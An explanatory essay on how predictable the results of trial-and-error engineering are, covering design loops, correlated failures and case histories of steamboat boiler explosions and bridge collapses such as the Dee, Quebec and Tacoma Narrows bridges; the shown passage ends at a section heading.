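# How Predictable Are the Results of Trial-and-Error Engineering?

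## What trial and error is, and what can be predicted about its results

Trial and error means improving a design by trying it, observing what goes wrong and changing it, without a theory that gives the answer in advance. Much of engineering started this way. Medieval masons built cathedrals without structural mechanics, and engineers had working steam engines before physicists had thermodynamics. Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, places neural networks (the programs behind current AI systems) in the same tradition, because theory is often scarce and developers adjust and test their designs until they work.

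A new technology built by trial and error has little record of its own, so people who want to predict what it will do look at older technologies that engineers also built without fully understanding them. If most of those turned out as their builders expected, that is some reason to expect the same of the new one; if most did not, that is some reason for caution. Either inference is only as strong as the similarity between the old technologies and the new one, and neither is much use until "predictable" is clearly defined.

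### The design loop

Someone with an unfamiliar oven who burns the first loaf, turns the heat down and bakes another is using trial and error. Each loaf is one design loop of building, observing and revising. The baker's guesses are informed, and Spescha stresses that a trial may rest on long experience or an elaborate hypothesis. It is still a trial because nobody can foresee the outcome. A technology developed partly from theory can therefore still be a product of trial and error. In an example Spescha takes from Walter Vincenti's history of aeronautics, French builders at the start of the twentieth century tested their aircraft by flying them. Modern designers do calculations and wind tunnel tests first, but they still go through many rounds before a design is ready for production.

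Designers learn more from some loops than from others. According to Spescha, fast progress requires results that are accurate, stable and detailed, and trials that are quick, cheap and easy to run side by side. A programmer sees an error message within seconds, while a randomised trial of a medical treatment may take years. Such differences in speed affect the feedback delay, the time between a design choice and the moment its harm becomes visible. A baker knows about a burnt loaf within the hour, but if the bread caused an illness thirty years later, the baker would go through thousands of loops without seeing any reason to change the recipe.

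Chip design offers some direct evidence that more experimental cycles help. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) describes a study in which Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School surveyed hundreds of integrated-circuit designers. An approach with many experimental cycles outperformed its rival by 220% in development effort, and Thomke attributed over 43% of that difference to experimentation strategy. He advised designers to begin in simulation, while errors are plentiful, and to switch to prototypes once simulation reveals fewer of them. He measured the effort needed to reach a working product, not whether the product surprised anyone after sale.

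Trial and error can also produce a rule that predicts well. *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public* (Hammack, 2021) describes how a mason sized the wall under a stone arch. He laid a rope along the template of the arch, folded it into thirds and marked the arch at the folds. He then stretched a straight rope from one mark down to the point where the arch met the wall, and extended the line by the same length. The horizontal width of that extension was the thickness he gave the wall, a little more than a fifth of the span. The method needed no arithmetic, and by Hammack's account only a small fraction of such buildings collapsed.

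The masons did not know why the rule worked. A stone column would have to be about 6,500 feet tall before it crushed the stones at its base, and the spire of Salisbury Cathedral is 404 feet tall, so the stone in a cathedral is nowhere near its limit. Hammack notes that a skyscraper built to the same proportions would collapse under its own weight. Extrapolation is using a design or rule outside the range of sizes and conditions in which people have tested it. A long run of successes inside that range is poor evidence about what happens beyond it.

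### Tinkering and selection

The mason and the baker are tinkerers. They look at a failure, guess its cause and pick the next change. In selection, a procedure scores many variants on a test, keeps the best and discards the rest. Nobody has to know why a variant did well or badly. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) compares one such procedure, the genetic algorithm, to breeding horses or corn. In Holland's version, a program holds a set of if-then rules, each with a strength that reflects its past contribution to performance. The algorithm crosses strong rules with one another and replaces weak ones with the offspring.

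Training a neural network is a similar process. A program again does the scoring and adjusting, but it repeatedly alters one large set of numbers instead of discarding whole variants. Developers also do their own trial and error, trying one set-up and then another.

This difference affects how well results can be predicted. A tinkerer usually has a reason, good or bad, for each part of a design, and another engineer can ask what it was. Selection leaves only a design and its score, and the design may contain anything that didn't hurt the score. The score is also normally a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, so a variant can score well without giving people what they want. Tinkerers can also have trouble telling which of their choices mattered, though to a lesser degree. Holland points out that a chess player learns at the end of a game whether she won or lost, but learns little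 about which early moves mattered.

### Systems with many interacting parts

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a rough definition that still serves. A complex system has a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer the behaviour of the whole. Weather is the everyday example. In a complex adaptive system, the parts also change in response to their surroundings and to one another. Think of a street market: a stallholder who cuts her prices changes what her neighbours charge, and by next week she is facing a different market from the one she had in mind. (Whether neural networks belong in this class is part of the dispute over advanced AI.)

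Trial and error can produce complex systems through a long series of failures if the pieces that already work survive them. Simon illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Suppose each watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, so he completes only about 44 watches in a million attempts ($0.99^{1000}$). Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a bigger one, and so on, and he completes a unit without interruption nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch, though counting the expected steps exactly gives nearer two thousand. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, hold that systems that evolve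 in this way can become more complex than their designers.

A complex system can still be predictable in some respects, so it matters which feature someone is trying to forecast. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, yet its pressure and temperature behave regularly because the random motions average out at the scale of the whole gas. According to Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, this requires the parts to fluctuate independently enough of one another. When particular parts strongly affect one another, as trees do in a forest fire or traders do in a market crash, the average doesn't reliably describe the whole system.

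### Four things to predict

Take a new model of car. There are at least four things one might want to know about it in advance:

- Average performance: how well the cars do overall, for instance how much fuel they burn per mile.
- The rate of failure: how often they fail for a given exposure, meaning the amount of use over which one counts the failures (person-miles, say).
- The failure modes: the distinct ways in which they go wrong, such as brakes that fade on a long descent.
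- Effects outside the system: what happens to people and things that are not part of the car, from the noise in the street to the village shop that closes because its customers now drive to town.

Some test drives will give a fair estimate of a car's average performance. Estimating its failure rate takes longer, and much longer if failures are rare. Counting failures reveals only the failure modes that have already occurred, so an engineer has to anticipate the others or discover them when they happen. Even thorough testing can miss effects outside the system, because the testers are watching the car. An aggregate prediction (a forecast of a total, average or rate) can therefore be correct in the same year that a particular event surprises everyone.

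Averages can also hide how performance varies under ordinary conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and B's depends on fog. Predicting how well C or D will do requires both facts. No simple formula fits E or F. A passenger can therefore use a map to judge whether A will handle a trip well, but has only the 62.5% average to go on for F.

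The same paper offers a formal measure. Leaving out some detail, the unpredictability of a system is

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,]$$

where $v$ is the outcome, $\hat{p}$ a forecast of it, $S$ a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse, and $F$ the set of forecasting methods that one can afford. $Q$ is the average penalty left over once the best of those methods has done its work. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with the squared error as the penalty, the best forecast is 0.7 and the remainder is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. No further study of the coin's past tosses will bring that down.

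Under this definition, a machine that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone does not make a machine good. Unpredictability is also relative to $F$. An explosion that surprised a builder might not have surprised a physicist fifty years later. Historical cases must therefore be judged by what a diligent person could have forecast with the methods of the day, which is harder to establish than what the builders did forecast. Somebody must also decide beforehand which outcomes to score, so the measure works well for averages and rates but poorly for a failure mode that nobody has imagined.

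### Prediction and control

Prediction and control are different achievements. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't change it, while a thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature without a weather forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites with approval the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control of AI. The thermostat suggests a weaker version of that view. Its designer had to predict only that switching on the heater would warm the room, and the warmth had to reach the sensor soon. If the sensor lagged six hours behind, the room would swing between too hot and too cold.

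Like a thermostat, trial and error can keep a technology under control without much foresight, provided that errors show early, people survive them, and someone can then correct them. For roughly these reasons, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam recommend many small trials in parallel, with each city trying its own policy and the others copying what works. They add that a wrong large-scale decision affects more of the system and is harder to reverse. A failure that engineers fix within a month and a harm that goes unnoticed for forty years may be equally unforeseen, but they are very different failures of control.

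### A thousand machines

Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, each with a 1% chance of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, the company should expect 10 a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 3. Most years will have between 4 and 16 failures, so the company can plan how many spare parts to stock.

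Now suppose that all the machines share a flaw that has a 1% chance each year of making them all fail at once. Each machine still has a 1% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is still 10. But each year now has either no failures or 1,000, so the standard deviation is $1000 \times \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, about 99.

The company's records would not help it much. If failures were independent, it would see about 100 of them in ten years, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. With the shared flaw, it would have a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of seeing none in that time, and a manager might well conclude that the machines were far safer than they are. Both fleets have 10,000 machine-years of exposure, but in the second fleet those amount to only ten observations, one per year.

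Real machines mostly fall in between. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two machines' failures raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. Average rates therefore predict little when failures share a cause, and copies of one design share at least that design's flaws.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give an example in which the precaution itself links the failures. Suppose 100 ladders each have a one in ten chance of falling. If they stand separately, the chance that all of them fall is 1 in $10^{100}$. Tying them together makes any single ladder much less likely to fall, but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. The small accidents that would have warned people also become rarer.

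### The choice of cases

The evidence below comes from seven kinds of technology: steamboat boilers, bridges, nuclear reactors and weapons, medicines, leaded petrol together with CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), the products of breeding and artificial selection, and language models, which are neural networks trained on text. They differ in how much theory the builders had, how long feedback took and how large the worst failure could be. Boilers exploded both before and after anyone understood the physics, so the two periods can be compared. Nuclear engineers had much more theory to work with but could run few trials. The harm from leaded petrol took decades to be recognised. A burst boiler kills people nearby, whereas CFCs affected the whole planet's atmosphere.

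Nobody drew these cases at random, so they can show what kinds of surprise occur, and under what conditions, but not how often surprises occur across engineering. Disasters also leave more of a record than successes. Governments hold inquiries into explosions, but hardly anyone writes about a boiler that ran for thirty years and was scrapped. Hammack repeats an old joke among engineers that a success is called a scientific miracle and a disaster an engineering failure. He counters it with the chapels and cathedrals of the Middle Ages, 500 in France alone, most of which stood. But he gives no count of collapses, and a building that fell early leaves little evidence, so this example also needs some care. A record of both failures and exposure deserves more weight than any list of famous accidents or survivors.

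## Steamboat boilers: explosions before and after the physics was understood

Builders of steamboats in the American West used high-pressure engines for decades before anyone understood what went on inside a boiler, and the boilers often blew up. Economists have since worked out how many exploded in each year from 1825 to 1860, and how far people travelled. Their figures can be used to check whether travel became safer, and whether it did so before or after scientists and lawmakers intervened.

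### Strong steam

The engines that James Watt sold in the late eighteenth century used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi) and relied on the vacuum that formed when the steam condensed. A high-pressure engine pushes its piston with steam at higher pressure, then vents it into the air. Its power depends on the piston's area times the pressure on it, so higher pressure allows a smaller engine. *High-Pressure, Part I*, a history of the western steamboat, compares two engines of 24 horsepower. The high-pressure engine had a cylinder nine inches across and weighed half a ton, while the Watt-type engine had a cylinder three times as wide and weighed four times as much. The smaller engine burned somewhat more fuel, but capital was scarce along the western rivers and wood was plentiful.

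Engineers knew about the danger from the start. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) describes how Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam because he expected boilers to explode. Some people have suspected that he was also protecting his business. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines anyway.

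Evans's theory of steam was wrong. He had read in an encyclopaedia that steam pressure doubles with every rise of 30 degrees Fahrenheit. By that rule, heating steam from 210 to 420 degrees would raise its pressure 128-fold, and he thought this would take only twice the fuel. According to modern steam tables, the increase is about 22-fold. His engines still sold well, and he assured his readers that builders knew how to make boilers strong enough "to work with perfect safety".

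*The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, dates the boiler explosion on the *Washington*, an early western boat with a high-pressure engine, to June 1816. Ten people died. The boat's builder, Henry Shreve, corrected a fault in the safety valves and sent it out again. Evans's family built only one steamboat, and it also exploded, killing eleven.

Watt had correctly predicted how the new engines would fail, but it is less clear that high pressure was the more dangerous choice. A congressional committee reported in 1832 that low-pressure boilers, mostly on eastern boats, had injured more people up to then. That count doesn't show which kind of boiler was more dangerous without figures for how far each kind of boat travelled.

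### Why a boiler bursts

By the end of the 1830s western builders had settled on a standard design, which Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) describe in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. Each boiler was a cylinder of quarter-inch wrought-iron plate, about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a fire at one end and two flues running through the water. A large boat might carry seven side by side.

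To find the stress in the wall, imagine slicing the cylinder in half along its length. Steam at pressure $p$ pushes the halves apart over an area of $2rL$, where $r$ is the radius and $L$ the length. Two strips of metal, each of thickness $t$ and length $L$, hold them together. The stress $\sigma$ is the force divided by the area of metal:

$$\sigma = \frac{p \times 2rL}{2tL} = \frac{pr}{t}$$

At 100 psi, the typical western boiler had a wall stress of $100 \times 21 / 0.25 = 8{,}400$ psi. Doubling the pressure doubles the stress, and so does losing half the thickness to rust. A boiler twice as wide needs plates twice as thick to be as safe.

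Cold, sound wrought iron breaks at about 50,000 psi, so a new boiler had a fair margin of safety. But much of that margin could disappear in use. Rivet holes weakened the plates, corrosion thinned them, and an engineer in a hurry could hang extra weight on the safety valve.

The fire could also weaken the boiler. Water keeps the iron plate beneath it close to the water's own temperature, even with flames on the other side. If the water level drops, the exposed plate gets much hotter and loses strength. Western boats usually exploded at or near a dock because the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fires going to save time on departure, so the water boiled away without being replaced.

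Rivermen knew that explosions were associated with low water in the boilers, but they could not explain why. The "doctor pump", which came into wide use shortly before 1852, provided a remedy because it could feed the boilers while the boat stood still.

Low water was only one of several causes of boiler explosions. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten, 1872) reprints a list of 1,046 explosions that Marten had compiled by 1866 as an engineer for an English boiler inspection company. The list covers boilers of all kinds, including those in factories, locomotives and ships.

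| Cause assigned | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates | 145 |
| Excess pressure, for instance from a wedged safety valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of an internal tube | 119 |
| Low water, deposits on the plates or bad setting | 114 |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |
| Uncertain | 397 |

Marten warned that many of these labels were probably wrong. If they are even roughly right, the most common cause accounts for only 22% of the explosions that were assigned one, so most of the explosions would still have happened if engineers had completely eliminated any single cause.

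Marten also explained why a small tear could destroy a ship. Under pressure, water stays liquid well above its normal boiling point. When the shell tears, the pressure drops, and the hot water turns rapidly to steam, which rips the shell open further. Investigators who saw the wreckage often mistook this second stage for the cause.

### The Franklin Institute experiments

By 1830 there were many competing explanations for the explosions. One was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that water pumped into a hot, nearly dry boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. These theories mattered in practice, because an engineer who believed the second one might hesitate to add water just when the boiler was running dry.

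In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about sixty people. Congress asked Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to investigate, and he gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and applied science. According to Invention & Technology, the federal government had never before paid for private research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, supervised the work between 1831 and 1836.

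His team built two test boilers. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across with brass ends, which let them compare the true water level with the gauge reading. The other was an iron cylinder three feet long and a foot across, set in a brick furnace. They went to an abandoned quarry outside the city for the most dangerous tests, in which they blew up boilers.

The experimenters found no sign that water decomposed into hydrogen and oxygen. When they injected water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. In a quarry, they raised the pressure in a boiler gradually until it exploded, which showed that an explosion did not require a sudden rise in pressure.

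The team also tested a safety device that French law required on steamboats: plugs of a metal alloy that would melt if the boiler got too hot. The experimenters found that steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy, so the plug no longer worked as intended. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube to protect it from the pressure while still exposing it to the heat. Meanwhile, a second group under Walter Johnson built machines to measure how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

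The Institute delivered its reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837. They refuted several popular theories and included sensible rules for design and maintenance, but few people on the rivers read them. As Langlois and colleagues recount, the report on explosions had a print run of 500 copies, plus instalments in the Institute's journal. The Commissioner of Patents did not issue long extracts until 1849, in 10,000 copies. Even then, people were slow to give up the old ideas. In 1866 an English jury blamed decomposed steam for an explosion at Leicester, but Marten thought the real cause was a manhole that had weakened the shell.

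### Explosions per mile travelled

Nobody knows exactly how many people steamboat explosions killed. One official estimate, which Leveson cites, is 233 explosions and 2,562 deaths in the United States from 1816 to 1848. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths at 3,270. Neither total shows whether boats were becoming more or less dangerous, because traffic was growing quickly.

Langlois and colleagues calculated the rate of explosions on the western rivers per person-mile, counting passengers and crew. The rate fell from 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.002 in 1860. The annual number of explosions rose from about 4 to about 6, while travel grew some 55-fold.

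Single years with so few explosions are noisy, so it helps to group several years together. The totals below come from multiplying the published rates by the published mileage.

| Years | Explosions | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 0.4 | 38 |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 11.0 | 8 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 20.8 | 2 |

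The year 1830 is missing because its published mileage repeats the figure for 1828. It was apparently still a terrible year. The rates given for 1830 would fit 15 explosions and 171 deaths over about 149 million person-miles, a plausible distance, so the mileage may be the only error.

The count of deaths is less reliable than the count of explosions. The figures imply 30 deaths in 1825, but Invention & Technology gives 60 for the explosion of the *Teche* alone that year. Taken at face value, the figures show that deaths per person-mile fell about 15-fold by 1860, less than half as much as explosions did. The average explosion killed between 7 and 8 people in 1825 and between 18 and 19 in 1860, when boats carried more people. Total deaths rose from 30 to 111, so a newspaper reader would have seen more deaths in 1860 even though travel had become much safer.

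By the 1840s, the risk from boiler explosions was not extraordinary by later standards. Explosions killed between 0.04 and 0.14 people per million person-miles that decade. Langlois and colleagues compare this with American driving in the 1920s, which killed about 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles. The comparison is rough, because the units differ and the steamboat figures leave out fires and collisions with submerged trees.

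### What the two laws did

On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the river, exploded near Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the death toll at 81, while Langlois and colleagues put it at 151. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, and after the explosion the House, which had been refusing to act, passed it too. White argues that fear of sudden and random death moved Congress, and that Americans had not otherwise changed their minds about regulation.

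The Act of 1838 required an inspection every six months but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Inspectors earned their living from the five-dollar fee owners paid for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

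The Act of 1852 was much stricter. It created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, let inspectors license engineers, and required an adequate supply of feed water and a safety valve locked against tampering by the crew. It also capped working pressure at 110 psi and required an annual hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Cold water under pressure stores little energy, so a weak boiler would leak or tear without exploding. In a typical western boiler rated at the legal limit, the test raised the wall stress from 9,240 to 13,860 psi. Inspectors could find a weak boiler this way before it killed anyone, but a cold test could not show how the boiler would behave if the crew let the water run low.

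Historians disagree about how much credit the lawmakers deserve. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), John G. Burke described how increasingly enlightened federal regulation replaced an unregulated system that had failed. Langlois and colleagues reply that boats were becoming steadily safer from the beginning. They credit many small improvements by anonymous craftsmen and changes in ownership. Boats with more than a few owners became rarer, and a single owner has more reason to train and watch the crew.

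To separate the effect of the laws from the trend, they fitted a regression to the logarithm of the explosion rate. With the age of the fleet and crowding on board held fixed, the rate fell by about 16% a year (a coefficient of −0.176) and was a further 65% lower in the years after the 1852 law (−1.049). The corresponding drop in the death rate was 83%. An equivalent term for the 1838 law was never statistically significant. The model accounted for 88% of the variation in the explosion rate but only 43% of the variation in the death rate, which makes sense if the number of deaths depends heavily on how many people happen to be near the boiler.

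They also projected the pre-1852 trend forward, as if the law had never passed. Multiplying their projection by the actual mileage gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. Under the same projection, boats would still have been more dangerous in 1860 than in 1853.

This is good evidence against Burke's picture of a failing system, and fairly good evidence that the second law worked. But the doctor pump, glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads all spread at about the same time as the 1852 law, and a variable that switches on after 1852 would also capture their effects. When the economists had the variable switch on in 1848 or 1850 instead, it had no significant effect, which at least places the change around 1852.

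The improvement before 1852 was also less steady than the paper suggests. The explosion rate was higher in 1835–38 than in 1831–34, then fell by more than half in 1839, the year after the first law. It's hard to see how inspections without criteria could have caused that drop, but it is so large that the paper's finding of no effect from the first law deserves less confidence than its finding about 1852. The paper is a first draft and doesn't report the regression that included the first law.

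### Insurers, inspectors and the code of 1914

In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 passengers, left Vicksburg with more than 2,000 people on board, most of them released Union prisoners of war. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) recounts that workers had just spent about thirty hours replacing a bulging section of one boiler with a thinner plate. By the formula for wall stress, a thinner plate carries more stress at the same pressure. The boiler exploded near Memphis, the boat burned, and probably more than 1,500 people died. *High-Pressure, Part I* gives about the same death toll for all explosions on the western rivers up to 1848. The official inquiry blamed the repair, low water, and water sloshing over hot metal as the boat rolled.

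The laws of 1838 and 1852 covered only steamboats, so factories could run boilers as they liked. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began to insure boilers on condition that its inspectors could examine them regularly. The company had a reason to be strict, unlike the inspectors of 1838, because it had to pay when a boiler burst. *Steam*, a trade handbook of the late 1880s, reports that by January 1888 the company's inspectors had made 799,582 inspections and found 522,873 defects, or about two for every three inspections.

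The same handbook favoured water-tube boilers because they limited the damage from a failure. A water-tube boiler holds its water in many small portions, so a tear is likely to stay local and cannot release all the water at once. The boiler can still fail, but a failure is much less likely to kill many people.

By the end of the nineteenth century, scientists understood steam far better than the Franklin Institute had, yet Thomson describes explosions in the United States as almost daily events. Leveson reports that they killed 383 people there in 1905 and 14 in Britain. The United States had about twice as many people, so population explains little of the difference. Leveson attributes the British improvement to strict standards that the authorities had begun to enforce in the later nineteenth century. Deaths per boiler would be better evidence, but she does not give the number of boilers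 in either country.

In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and investigators attributed the disaster to a hidden defect. Inspectors at the time checked boilers mainly by eye, and dye tests for fine cracks did not come into use until the 1940s. After a second factory explosion in 1906, Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908.

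The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then issued the first edition of a national code in 1914, 98 years after the explosion on the *Washington*. Much of it was very basic, defining the maximum working pressure, the minimum spacing between rows of rivets and the minimum capacity of relief valves. Most American states later wrote it into law. Thomson reports that American boiler explosions had fallen almost to zero by about 1970, even though pressures had risen from about 150 psi to 2,400 psi in power stations. He credits better steel, welding, inspection and operation, and a better understanding of how metal cracks.

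### Leveson's comparison with software

In 1992, when engineers were starting to put computers in charge of aircraft, reactors and medical machines, Leveson used the steam engine to warn programmers. She thought software resembled early boilers because methods for writing reliable software had lagged behind rapidly improving hardware, just as boilers had once lagged behind engines. Much later, people began using the steam engine as a measure of how hard it is to align AI with human intentions.

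Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers removed the hardware interlocks that were standard on such machines and trusted software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses in seven accidents, some of them fatal, before the manufacturer put hardware protection back. Early boiler makers had also relied on safety devices, mainly valves and lead plugs, without understanding how boilers failed or how operators would treat them. Operators often overrode the devices to get more work done, and took most of the blame when a boiler exploded.

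Leveson called trial and error a time-tested but very slow way of accumulating engineering knowledge, and wanted engineers to turn their experience into hypotheses and test them. In the meantime, she advised them to keep things simple. A Canadian utility had built a reactor shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code, and could check it with formal methods. A British system then under review had 100,000 lines, which she considered too many for such methods. She also thought that making a technology simpler and safer was more practical than campaigning against it as Watt had.

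The comparison between boilers and software is weakest where failures share a cause. Boilers of the same design still differed in their rust, repairs and crews, so they mostly burst one at a time, whereas copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Some aircraft makers had tried to get around this by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. Leveson pointed to experiments that cast doubt on the method's assumption that the versions fail independently. She also noted that computers were beginning to control systems capable of large-scale destruction, where even a few accidents could be disastrous.

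## Bridges: building longer than experience covered

Boiler makers built thousands of boilers of about the same size, so they could learn something about the rest when one exploded. Builders of large bridges get far fewer trials and rarely build exactly the same bridge twice. When a design works, they extrapolate, using it for a longer span or with less material.

In 1977, two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, described how building longer bridges than experience covered leads to collapse. According to Brady's summary of their argument in *The 30 year failure cycle*, designers neglect some effect because it hardly matters in the early bridges of a given type. As spans grow, the effect becomes more important, and eventually it brings down a bridge that satisfies every accepted rule.

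### The Dee Bridge, 1847

British railway engineers of the 1840s often used cast-iron beams. Founders seldom cast them longer than about 30 feet, so for longer spans engineers joined several end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester had the longest spans of this kind, at almost 100 feet. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked the design but approved it in 1846, largely because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

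In May 1847, just after workers added a load of gravel to the roadbed, the bridge collapsed under a train and five people died. Brady attributes the collapse to lateral torsional buckling, in which a beam twists and bends sideways instead of breaking downwards. A long ruler stood on its edge will do the same if pressed. The wrought-iron ties made this worse by adding compression and bending to the beams.

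Shorter bridges gave engineers little warning of sideways buckling, and a rough calculation shows why. For a thin beam of fixed cross-section, the evenly spread load that breaks it falls with the square of its length, but the load that buckles it sideways falls with the cube. Making the beam three times as long divides the first load by 9 and the second by 27. A beam that would break before it buckled at 30 feet may therefore buckle first at 90 feet. Stephenson's beams were thicker than those of a 30-foot bridge, so these exact ratios don't apply to them, but an engineer who checked only for breaking could still miss the change.

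After an inquest, the government appointed a royal commission to study the use of iron in railway bridges. Stephenson escaped blame. The historian James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes, thought this was fair, because many of the most distinguished engineers of the day had the same "group myopia".

### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

In a cantilever bridge, arms reach out from the piers towards the middle of the gap. The Forth Bridge in Scotland was an immediate success and made the type popular for heavy trains. Its engineers made it massive because a storm had blown down the nearby Tay Bridge in 1879. The designers of the Quebec Bridge, over the St. Lawrence River, planned a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's. According to Griggs (2022), the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had recommended adding 200 feet to the span.

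If an engineer makes every dimension of a 1,600-foot bridge an eighth larger, its weight rises by 42% ($1.125^3$), but the cross-sections that carry the weight grow by only 27% ($1.125^2$). The stress from the bridge's own weight therefore rises by an eighth. The stress at which a column buckles depends on its proportions, which haven't changed, so the larger bridge is closer to buckling.

At Quebec the engineers also got the bridge's weight wrong. The bridge fell in 1907, while still under construction, when some of its compression members buckled. Of the 86 workers on it, 11 survived. Design Observer (2013) directly attributes the disaster to the error in weight.

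The compression members were also beyond engineers' experience. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* quotes a critic who complained that engineers had applied rules proved on ordinary columns to enormous pillars of thick steel plate. "Except in the light of theory," he wrote, "these structures are virtually unknown."

The bridge failed through bad management as well as extrapolation. The royal commission found that the design and construction had been disorganised and that the engineers had shown too little respect for the size of the structure. In Petroski's account, Cooper oversaw the work without ever visiting the site. The principal designer, Peter Szlapka, did visit, but he had no field experience and couldn't interpret the warning signs.

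### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940

A suspension bridge hangs its roadway from cables. Wind destroyed several light, flexible ones in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures. He stiffened his own bridges with trusses (deep open frameworks along the deck) and diagonal stays. This worked so well that by the 1930s designers had largely stopped considering that wind could move a deck up and down.

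The deflection theory, which accounts for how a loaded cable changes shape, also gave them a new reason to leave out the stiffening. According to the theory, the cables of a long span do much to steady it under traffic. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, took this further than anyone before him. The bridge's main span was 2,800 feet long and only about 39 feet wide, a ratio of 72 to 1, which was more than twice that of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge.

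Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had proposed a truss 25 feet deep. Moisseiff replaced it with solid girders 8 feet deep, which were cheaper. As The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* explains, wind could not pass through the girders as it could through an open truss, so it had to flow above and below the deck.

The deck began to rise and fall in waves during construction, and continued to do so after the bridge opened on 1 July 1940. Engineers added cables and investigated further remedies, but Griggs reports that no one believed the bridge was unsafe. On the morning of 7 November, the wind rose from 38 to 42 miles per hour. The deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute until shortly after 10 o'clock, when it suddenly began twisting about 12 times a minute instead. The roadway tilted up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span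 fell into the water. All the people got off in time, but a dog left in a car died.

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, concluded that the bridge was well designed for the static forces that engineers usually considered, including a steady sideways push from the wind. They blamed its extreme flexibility and its small capacity to absorb dynamic forces. Nobody had realised that motions which had wrecked much lighter and shorter bridges could threaten one this large. (Othmar Ammann had worked extensively with Moisseiff, so he wasn't a wholly detached judge.)

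This surprise was partly avoidable. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state transport department (WSDOT), describes an article that J. K. Finch of Columbia University published four months after the collapse. Finch reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and said that the difficulties with wind "had simply been forgotten". Sibly and Walker also pointed to wind-driven motion in other suspension bridges before Tacoma, from small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge to potentially destructive ones in the Thousand Islands Bridge. A designer who looked into these cases could have suspected trouble, even if no theory of the time would have told him the wind speed at which his deck would twist.

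### Why it wasn't simple resonance

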